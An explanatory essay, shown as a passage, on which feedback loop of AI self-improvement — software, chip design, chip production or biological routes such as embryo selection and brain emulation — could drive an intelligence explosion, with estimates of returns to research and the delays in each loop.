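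Cheng and colleagues also found a problem with the reward. Completing a chip design after every attempt would take too long, so AlphaChip learns from a quick estimate of quality. They compared this estimate with the final results for 30 layouts, using a scale on which 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power, and less than 0.1 for area and timing. They included only layouts that already scored well, which tends to make agreement look weaker, but chip designers need to choose among good layouts.

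In Google's blind internal comparison in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Goldie and colleagues say that licence terms prevent them from publishing a comparison with these tools. A second team at Google reproduced the results before the company released the code. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated complaints about it and in 2024 published an addendum that upheld the work.

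Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, because the company depends far more on its TPUs than on one research paper. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, since outsiders can't test other methods on Google's private designs. That question matters less for self-improvement than the long dispute over it suggests, because AlphaChip handles one stage of design, and getting better at that stage doesn't help it invent a better architecture or a better version of itself.

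### Language models as chip designers

General language models can do more of the job. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. The model redesigned circuits that add and multiply numbers. One new multiplier needed about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the AI's changes shrank the logic in the chip's two main calculating units by about 13% and 10%.

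If the whole chip had shrunk that much, the same area of silicon could hold 11% to 15% more computing power. Doubling the computing power would take five to seven such improvements in a row. The actual gain was smaller because these changes didn't shrink the memory and some other parts of the chip.

OpenAI's models have since improved designs at AMD, one of the largest chip companies. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) presents this as the same approach applied to another firm's hardware. The models rewrote circuit code for important parts of AMD's top graphics processor and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, with smaller improvements in other parts. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. AMD has used some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacturing. These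 results are more impressive than Jalapeño's because AMD had already heavily optimised its designs.

Jalapeño also shows how long one cycle of the chip technology loop takes compared with the software loop. It is an inference chip, meaning it runs trained models but doesn't train new ones. This makes it useful for self-improvement, because automated researchers are trained models. Shan and colleagues found that it outperformed every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several leading open models. But about a year and a half passed between GPT-4o's first work on the design and the published tests. In that time, software would have become about 16 times as efficient if it had kept to the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models by the time the chip was ready.

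The start-up Architect Labs has gone further towards full automation. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, a design for an AI chip that its AI system produced and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that the AI wrote all the circuit code, tests and supporting software, and that it can usually produce and check a new version within 48 hours of a change to the specification. A model running on Redwood also found improvements to Redwood's own timing and software, which is a small self-improvement loop.

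Nobody has manufactured Redwood yet. It runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to imitate other circuits. Architect Labs projects that a manufactured version would process 1.75 times as much as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and use a little over half the power. The Jetson is a small computer for robots and other devices, so we can infer little about data centre chips from the comparison. Still, Redwood's design and verification took two weeks, which is so far below the usual time that even taking much longer on a large chip would be a big improvement.

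Other companies were founded to use AI to design better chips, which can in turn improve AI. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, which investors have valued at $4 billion. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview* describes a language model that the company trained from scratch for $32 million. The company uses a private version of the model in its chip design platform. It reports up to 16 times better training efficiency on code than the open recipe it started from, but this is a software gain and doesn't measure how much better the company's chips will be. Another start-up, Cognichip, says it can cut chip design from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

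These companies all have difficulty getting data. 虎嗅网 argues that the main obstacle is that the best designs and the experience behind them stay inside established chip companies, which may see a start-up with its own chips as a competitor. Forethought also points out that chip research experts pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, whereas AI laboratories can record their own researchers at work. OpenAI's partnership with AMD, and another with the design software company Synopsys, are ways to get around this problem.

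### Are the returns to chip research really so high?

Moore's law has become much harder to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

But their figures also imply that chip research has been very productive. The 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r is about 5. The definition of r uses all the research done so far, but when yearly research grows at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. Forethought's *Once AI Research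 is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also uses a figure of about 5, which comes from an earlier report by Davidson that measured computing power per dollar.

One objection is that the effort in this calculation includes equipment as well as labour. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which treats spending on laboratory equipment as if it were wages. AI can replace the researchers but not the equipment. Forethought assumes that labour makes up 60% of the inputs, which lowers r to about 3. It then doubles r because better chips also allow companies to train smarter models, and reduces it because easy improvements run out. The result is about 4, or somewhat less if experts are right that current chip technology is nearing its limits.

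Whether r is 3 or 5 makes little difference to the speed of the loop. Solomonoff's model assumes that ideas never get harder to find, which amounts to an infinite r, and in the simplified version the infinite series then adds up to 4 years. It adds up to 4.7 years if r is 5 and 5.4 years if r is 3. A fixed year of manufacturing for each generation is a much bigger obstacle, because the total then grows without limit.

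The need for equipment could lower r by more than Forethought's adjustment does. As with software, multiplying r by labour's share is right only if the elasticity of substitution, here between labour and equipment, is 1. Researchers who develop a new manufacturing process have to make test wafers, measure them and try again, and each round can take weeks. A million AI researchers sharing one experimental production line might not make much more progress than a thousand would. Better simulations would help, as they would in software research, but researchers would still have to check them against real silicon.

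AI's achievements so far also differ from the progress in the historical record. Bloom and colleagues measured the number of transistors on a chip, which grew mainly because manufacturers learned to make transistors smaller. The successes at Google, OpenAI and Architect Labs are in circuit design and layout, using whatever transistors the factory offers. A high r for manufacturing research doesn't show that design research has equally high returns. Also, a 10% saving in area can't be repeated indefinitely on the same circuit.

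If AI does learn to improve manufacturing, chips could still improve a great deal. Forethought estimates that they could become about 100 times as good (between six and seven doublings) within the current technology. They could become about a million times as good if engineers approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information. The larger gain would require the kind of new technology that Solomonoff assumed in his model.

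The chip technology loop could also help cause an explosion even if it does not close by itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the simulation, fully automating software research produced an explosion within six years, even with only 5% automation elsewhere.

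### What it takes to build more chips

The chip production loop doesn't need new ideas, because factories can make more of the same chips and the extra chips can run more AI. But chip factories are slow to build. They need clean rooms, because a single dust particle can ruin a chip, as well as extremely pure water, special gases and a very reliable power supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Its first factory in Japan took about two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024.

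A factory for the most advanced chips needs lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers. A second factory is of little use without more of these machines, and ASML can't build many more unless its suppliers expand too. The finished chips need data centres, and the data centres need power stations, transmission lines and transformers, all of which depend on other factories for their parts.

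AI could speed some of this up without robots by designing the buildings, ordering parts earlier, spotting mistakes and telling construction workers what to do next. But there are only so many electricians, welders and machine technicians, and training more takes years. If the amount of AI kept doubling while the number of workers stayed the same, physical work would soon hold everything up. To close the production loop, AI needs robots that can do this work and also build more robots.

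Chip factories already use a lot of automation. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, and people rarely touch them. The remaining work, in and outside the factories, is harder to automate because it varies so much. Technicians install and repair machines, builders work on sites that change every day, and miners must adapt to what they find underground. Forethought notes that robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI.

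Robots are also still scarce. The International Federation of Robotics estimates that about 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years. Most of these robots repeat a fixed set of movements in one place, and people do much of the work of building them. A self-sustaining loop would need more capable robots and a much shorter doubling time.

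### When robots build robots

Once robots can do all the work, growth could continue at a steady rate, because if a thousand robots can build a thousand more in a year, two thousand can build two thousand more in the next. Unlike additional software researchers, who may duplicate each other's work, a second team of robots can build a second factory from the same plans.

This gives an r of 1, so growth is steady. If the robots also improve their own design or learn to build factories more efficiently, which Forethought considers likely, r rises above 1 and growth accelerates.

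An r slightly above 1 would accelerate growth only gradually, though. If the first doubling of robots and factories takes two years and r is 1.1, the fifth doubling takes about 19 months. All five doublings take 8.9 years, compared with 10 if r is 1. This could still lead to enormous growth over several decades, but AI companies would barely notice the acceleration in the first few years.

Doubling the robots doubles the output only if everything else doubles too, including the mines, the lithography machines, the power stations and the suppliers of every small part. If robots could build everything except the lithography machines, the supply of advanced chips would stop growing once ASML reached its maximum output. A closed production loop would therefore have to automate a large part of the industrial economy, because a company that automated only its chip factories would then be limited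 by its suppliers.

Raw materials could also lower the returns, since miners usually take the richest and most accessible deposits first. Forethought replies that when materials became scarce in the past, innovation more than made up for it. That was true when the economy grew by a few per cent a year. If industry doubled every year or two, engineers would have much less time to find substitutes or open new mines, but far more AI to help them.

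Construction time wouldn't stay fixed either, because robots could work through the night and build many factories at once from standard parts. But some steps have to wait for others, and a new chip factory needs testing and adjustment before most of its chips work. If building and starting a factory still took two years, the loop would complete only five generations in a decade. Growth could still be fast if each generation of factories were much larger than the last. If the number of factories tripled each time, five generations would multiply it by 243.

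The supply of energy sets a much more distant limit. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if solar panels in space captured all of the sun's output. Long before that, people will have to do much of the work of building the first large group of capable robots. Most of the 4.7 million existing robots are fixed in place, so they couldn't serve as a construction workforce even if a breakthrough in AI gave them all better control software almost overnight.

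## Biological routes: enhanced humans, emulated brains and living neurons

A human brain grows without the factories that robots and computer chips need. It runs on about 20 watts, and until recently nothing else could do scientific research. Some early writers on the intelligence explosion therefore thought that better brains, or copies of brains, might start it.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge listed four ways to get beyond human intelligence: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human mind. He thought amplifying people's intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because the hardest problems had already been solved in humans.

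The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter summary written for a reading group, his paths were AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, from the same series, Bostrom thought that emulation and biological enhancement would both probably work after enough gradual progress, whereas the path to AI was less clear. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, 46% of participants at conferences on human-level AI thought emulation might contribute to it, compared with none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

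AI has since advanced much faster than any of the biological paths. But the route Vinge considered easier also included people working in teams with computers. AI companies now do their research this way, so that kind of amplification is already part of the software loop.

### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The process becomes recursive if some of the children become scientists and find better ways to select the next generation.

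Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces some of their results, reports that they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the IQs of a couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. On average, the best of ten random draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos is

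1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points

The best of a hundred embryos would be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 18.8 points, which is only about seven points more than the gain from the best of ten.

These gains require a score that ranks the embryos perfectly, and real scores are much worse. *Embryo selection*, an essay that extends Shulman and Bostrom's work, puts the maximum gain at 9 points for scores based on single-letter differences in DNA. It estimates that the best score available in 2016 would have added about 3 points. The more sceptical *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the most parents could gain from ten embryos at 6 points. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* reports that companies already sell predictions of intelligence to IVF patients, and it quotes a description of embryo selection as "super crude".

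A modest gain could still matter for research, because it would greatly increase the number of exceptionally able people. If everyone in a country gained 11.5 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, about nine times as many people would score above 145. With a 6-point gain, about three and a half times as many would. But if only a tenth of parents used selection, the larger gain would raise the number by about 85%. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, though larger effects could build up over several generations.

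The delay is a bigger problem than the size of the gain. A child needs 20 to 30 years to become a researcher. In 25 years, an AI company could complete a hundred consecutive three-month training runs. If each run made its AI just 2% better, the AI would be about seven times as good by the end. Chan and colleagues similarly compare workforce growth. After full automation, even today's pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the number of automated researchers by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

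### Many generations in the laboratory

Iterated embryo selection could produce much larger gains. Scientists would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos. They could then repeat the process without waiting for anyone to be born. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less.

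Iterated embryo selection could theoretically raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations, according to the encyclopedia entry of that name on an effective altruism forum. The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells. Scientists would also need many initial donors or extra selection against harmful genes to avoid the effects of inbreeding. The children would be less closely related to their parents, which might put many parents off.

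Ten rounds of selection at six months each would take five years, and the first children would need about 25 more years to grow up and become researchers who could improve the method themselves. Iterated selection could therefore make each cycle of improvement far more productive, but each cycle would still take decades.

### Would smarter people keep finding improvements?

Robin Hanson raised a more general doubt in a 1998 reply to Vinge. He thought each gain in intelligence would probably be harder to find than the last, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of more schooling eventually falls. People who expect an intelligence explosion often imagine an engineer who makes herself 1% smarter, then uses her new intelligence to do it again. This assumes that the next 1% is no harder to find than the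 last.

He also pointed out that average IQ scores had risen a lot over the previous century without the rise accelerating. *SRG 4* puts this rise, the Flynn effect, at about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century. Four decades of it would match the gain from perfect selection among ten embryos, yet it didn't lead to runaway growth in human intelligence. Computers had also made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design work kept getting harder.

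The Flynn effect is a weak test of a self-improvement loop, because few of the people who scored higher worked on raising scores further, and a higher IQ score doesn't necessarily mean better research. But Hanson's doubt seems right for ordinary embryo selection. Once geneticists have a perfect genetic score, smarter successors can't improve it, and they can gain more only by producing more embryos or finding a different method. Building that score would also take data from about a million people, by the physicist Stephen Hsu's very rough estimate, and smarter geneticists would still have to collect that data.

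### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Vinge thought that an interface carrying only 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims, and that one connected to the optic nerve might carry about a million.

Most of today's brain implants are meant to restore lost abilities. Neuralink's device, which the company first implanted in a person in 2024, has 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had used implants to communicate at 62 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy researcher can already communicate faster by talking.

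To speed up research much, a brain-computer interface would have to give scientists something they can't get from their eyes, hands and a screen. Faster input and output would help only a little. If a researcher spends 10% of her time typing, making the typing instant would let her work about 11% faster. Bostrom thought interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence because they carry serious health risks, our senses already work very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He also doubted that people could download knowledge from one brain to another, since each brain represents concepts in its own way.

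An implant could instead connect the researcher to an AI that does part of her thinking. But as one commenter on *SRG 4* said about teams of humans and AI, most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The AI could do the same work without the implant, and its developer could improve it without surgery. To start a separate loop of self-improvement, an interface would have to improve the researcher's own judgement more than a conversation with the same AI would.

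### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation could remove the delay of human childhood. The aim is to copy a brain in enough detail that the computer model works for the same reasons as the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out how to do this in a 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) reviews the work done since.

They keep the roadmap's distinction between an emulation and a simulation, which only needs to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

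To emulate a brain, scientists first preserve it chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. This scanning process destroys the brain. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which others. Next, scientists turn the map into a model by working out how each neuron behaves and how strong each connection is. Finally, they run the model with a real or simulated body. Bostrom thought human brain emulation might be possible by very roughly the middle of this century.

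Scientists have completed the mapping only for very small animals:

| Animal | Largest map showing individual connections | What models can do |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a tiny worm) | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | Walk and groom in a simulated body |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, with tracing and correction still under way in 2025 | Reproduce some responses to moving images |
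| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Represent parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Run simplified networks approaching the brain's size, as a test of the hardware |

The fruit fly is the most advanced case of brain emulation. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge, and fires if the total is high enough. The simulated fly walked, turned and cleaned its antennae, with a reported behaviour accuracy of 91%. This suggests a wiring map captures a surprising amount of behaviour. But the connections didn't change with experience, so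 the fly couldn't form memories, and an emulated scientist with the same limitation couldn't learn from experiments.

In September 2026, Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and their partners presented a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The map took ten years to make and covers about 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*. People online were soon training simulated fly brains to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that a master's student used GPT-6 to get a fly brain flying in *Minecraft* in two days. With AI's help, putting a finished map into a game is therefore already much quicker than making the map.

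### The distance to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The real price might be higher, because mammalian neurons are large and complicated and take people longer to check. A further thousandfold reduction would cut the cost to $8.6 billion, which a large technology company could afford. The scan would also need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of storage (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though new compression methods can shrink such data by up to 128 times.

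A connectome also leaves out much of what a model needs, including many of the molecules that determine how strongly neurons affect each other. Recording living neurons can fill some of these gaps, but scientists have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They have reached about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about 1% in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to stay limited in larger brains, so scientists will have to learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. The physicist Richard Jones argues that it would have to model individual molecules, which he considers infeasible.

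Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so more people and money could speed up the field a lot. AI could help too, and improved AI tracing is one reason mapping has become so much cheaper. But an AI good enough to solve the remaining problems in neuroscience would probably also be very good at AI research, so the software loop would have a head start.

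### After the first emulation

A working human emulation would be software, so its owner could copy it as quickly as a file, and every copy would start with the original's education. Researchers could change one copy, check whether it thinks better, and restore the earlier version if it doesn't. Brain emulation would then be part of the software loop, with the same dependence on chips and the same uncertainty about whether ideas get harder to find. Hanson accepted in 1998 that uploaded people might produce bursts of growth by making the easy modifications first and by escaping biological limits on reproduction.

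Emulations could also run faster than people. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce what he called strong superhumanity, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever lead to a human insight. A sped-up emulation of a good scientist would be far more useful than one of a dog, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

An emulated human brain might be very expensive to run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The largest AI chips they consider hold 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven chips. If each human neuron needs as much memory as a mouse neuron, one human emulation would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. A company with a million chips could run only about 110 to 220 emulated researchers, compared with the earlier estimate of at least 2 million AI researchers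 for OpenAI. The emulations could partly make up for their small number by thinking faster, if the connections between chips were fast enough. The company could also look for ways to shrink them, but if it already had capable AI, it would have little reason to use emulations for research.

### Living neurons as hardware

Scientists can also grow neurons on a chip and use them to compute. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that a culture of about 800,000 neurons learned to play a simple version of the video game *Pong*. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells and recorded their activity, which was used to move the paddle. In 2025 the company began selling the CL1, a machine that keeps human neurons alive on a chip so other laboratories can run their own programs on them.

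The *Pong* culture had nearly six times as many neurons as Eon's simulated fly, yet it could do much less. Evolution shaped the connections between the fly's neurons for survival, whereas the cultured cells formed their network without that shaping. Living neurons also lack software's greatest advantage, which is easy copying. A company can put a trained AI on a million chips, but each new culture has to learn for itself because there is no way to transfer what another dish has learned. Even recording all of a culture's connections with an electron microscope would kill it. AI could help design better cultures, but there is no sign yet that cultures can do useful AI research.

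Still, biology can make computing tissue very quickly. Forethought points out that a population of fruit flies can double in days, while a chip factory takes years to build. If the population doubled every five days, one fly would become about 260,000 in three months. Their brains would contain about 36 billion neurons in total, a little under half as many as a human brain.

Those flies couldn't work together on a training run, since a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs. Forethought uses flies to show that very fast copying is physically possible, not to propose computing with them. It says flexible chips might take longer to make than fly brains, but that evolution probably didn't find the fastest possible way to copy computing power. The example is therefore better evidence about how fast a future chip production loop might run than about whether living neurons will start an explosion.

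### When biology could still come first

Biology could come first if AI research stopped for long enough. Suppose governments halted AI development in 2027 and parents began selecting embryos the next year. The first of those children would become researchers in about 2053, and the children they helped to select would do so in about 2080. A ten-year halt would do almost nothing for this route. The halt would have to last at least 25 years for the first selected children to become researchers, and several times longer for any sign of acceleration.

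Emulation would have a better chance than enhanced humans during a halt in AI development, because it depends on technical progress rather than on how fast children grow up. Bostrom's rough date of mid-century would fall within a 25-year halt. Emulation could have the same chance without a halt if AI progress stalled for decades while neuroscience continued. But partial success might also restart AI progress, since researchers who learned how brains store memories or form concepts could use those ideas in a program nothing like a human.

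The terms of a halt would therefore matter as much as its length. A ban on training large AI models might not cover emulation, and might even draw AI researchers and money into it. Emulation would be much harder if the ban also covered the AI tools that trace neurons. If governments limited each data centre to a few thousand chips, a human emulation might be too large to run, and the main biological route left would be human enhancement, which takes 25 years per generation.

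## Which loop would come first, and how fast it would run

Unless AI progress stops for decades, biology is too slow to come first, and the deployment loop would mainly help software research. The main candidates are therefore software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate software research first, and the software loop also has the shortest delays. But its feedback may be the weakest of the three, so self-improvement could easily start in software and accelerate only when AI improves chips as well.

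### What AI would automate first

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, partly because AI companies are well placed to automate their own work. All of it happens on computers, and the companies can collect data on how their researchers work and try out a replacement immediately. A company that wants faster AI progress also has the most to gain from automating the work that produces results soonest.

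Chip technology comes next because Forethought defines it as the thinking part of chip research, which also happens on computers. But the jobs vary more than those in AI companies, the people who know how to do them mostly work outside those companies, and the results are harder to check. An AI can find out within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster, but testing a new manufacturing step requires real wafers. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) adds that slow tasks produce training data slowly, which makes automation more gradual. Chip production comes last because it includes mining, transport, construction and repairs, which require advanced robots.

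The evidence so far fits this order. The length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues calculate that if this continues, AI will be able to do research projects that take people several months by mid-2028. (Finishing a long project is not the same as choosing a good one, which AI still does badly.)

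Nobody has a comparable trend for hardware. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) reviews four decades of tools that sped up particular steps of chip development, from automatic circuit checking in the 1980s to today's AI agents. It finds no reliable figure for how much faster whole projects have become, and benchmarks don't show that agents can deliver a working chip. The AMD chips that contain circuits rewritten by OpenAI's models will be a better test when they come back from the factory.

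The order applies to full automation, and partial automation of the different loops will overlap a lot. AI wrote all the circuit code for Architect Labs' Redwood chip while people at AI companies were still choosing the experiments. Chip production could also speed up before there are good robots. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI-directed workers will become about as productive as today's best workers, or more so, which could increase the physical economy by a moderate factor.

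### How long each loop takes

The main delays run from about three months for training a model to years for building a chip factory. Ord gives a wider range, from seconds for an AI rewriting its own harness to decades for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography.

Delays also vary widely within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but if ASML invents a better lithography machine, someone has to build and install it before it can print anything. Forethought doesn't expect a loop to move at the speed of its slowest part, because AI companies will pursue the quickest improvements first and better AI may then shorten the longer delays. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) similarly concludes that traditional methods of hardware design can't keep up with AI, but that AI tools and reusable chip components could greatly shorten the design cycle.

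The delays might shrink a great deal but never fall below some minimum. Ord shows that growth could then keep accelerating without ever having a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability would reach infinity. Suppose an AI's capability score squares in every cycle, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, and no cycle takes less than a month. This is far faster than exponential growth. But a year has room for at most twelve cycles, and each one adds a finite amount, so the score is still finite at the end of the year.

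To reach an asymptote, the AI would have to fit infinitely many cycles into a finite time. It would do this if each cycle took half as long as the last, as in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. Ord proves that growth has an asymptote exactly when the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even small and falling gains can meet the second condition.

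Nobody in this debate expects AI to become infinitely capable, but the result helps predict the likely shape of an explosion. If each cycle improves AI by the same percentage, progress will accelerate for as long as AI keeps shortening the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth will be exponential and very fast, and it will slow down later as the possible improvements run out. Ord adds that this is no reason to relax, because AI research running at a constant ten times its current speed would still produce a decade of progress every year.

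### What a three-month delay does to an explosion

The earlier worked example for software, in which progress becomes more than ten times as fast after 17 months, has no delay in it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take the same growth formula and let the size of the AI workforce depend on how good the software was some time ago. They prove that any fixed delay removes the asymptote, whatever the value of r. If r is above 1, the number of orders of magnitude gained eventually doubles every

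delay × ln 2 / ln r

With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, this is 6.4 months.

Solving their equation numerically shows how much the delay matters early on. The table assumes that software efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months and that AI then takes over all the research.

| | Software 1,000 times as efficient | Software a million times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress at the current pace | 45 months | 90 months |
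| r = 1.39 with a three-month delay | About 24 months | About 32 months |
| r = 1.39 with no delay | 18 months | 19 months |

With the delay, progress after 18 months is only about two and a half times as fast as at the start, instead of more than ten times. But the explosion still becomes sudden later, with the first thousandfold gain taking two years and the next about eight months.

These figures would underestimate the speed if some improvements reached the workforce sooner. Li and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover a system with an additional, instant form of feedback, and a company that updated its harness every day would have something close to that. But a company can't eliminate the delay by adding more researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that faster research speeds up the feedback only up to a limit set by the length of the development cycle.

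The same formula can compare the loops, and it shows that a high r can make up for a long delay. If r is 4 for chip technology and each cycle takes a year, the orders of magnitude gained eventually double every six months, slightly faster than in the software example. If r is 1.1 for chip production and a factory takes two years, they eventually double every 14.5 years.

However, chip technology would start out improving much more slowly. Software efficiency already doubles every 4.5 months, while chips have historically taken about two years. Software could therefore go through several doublings before the first AI-designed generation of chips was ready, even if the chip loop were stronger in the long run.

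### Which loops are strong enough to accelerate

Forethought's judgements about the three loops can be compared side by side. Each chance is for one loop alone, after full automation, and the room for growth is how much effective compute can increase before physical limits stop further progress.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
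| Chip technology | Many months to adopt new technology and print chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

Forethought calls its figures for the chances and the room for growth very rough. The chances are judgements informed by estimates of r. They leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

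The loops can also work together. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% for all three. If software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate would be about 82%. The lower estimate of 75% implies that the two tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because the same mistake about diminishing returns would affect both.

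The software loop doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much the productivity of AI research increases with each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the increase is at least 15%. They calculate that it has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, with strong signs that it is rising. The calculation relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which disagree widely. Still, it suggests that the loop has more than half the strength it needs while people are still doing much of the research.

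### How much automation an explosion needs

AI won't automate one loop completely before it starts on the next, so it would be useful to know what happens when it does part of the work in each. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for this. In their model, growth becomes explosive if

fY + 1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI has automated, from 0 to 1, in software research (fS), hardware research (fH), research that improves technology in the rest of the economy (fA), and the production of goods and services (fY). The numbers in front of fS, fH and fA are the returns to research effort, r, which are 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.53 for other technology. fY is in the condition because higher output pays for more research.

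For the hardware term, for example, suppose AI does 20% of hardware research and the amount of AI labour doubles. The total research input then rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. With an r of 5, hardware eventually becomes 2^(0.2 × 5) = 2 times as good, so the first doubling of AI labour produces another one. The sum of the four terms is the number of further doublings that each doubling of AI labour produces, and growth is explosive if that number is greater than one.

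| What AI automates | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All software research and nothing else | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research and nothing else | 5 × 0.2 | 1.00 |
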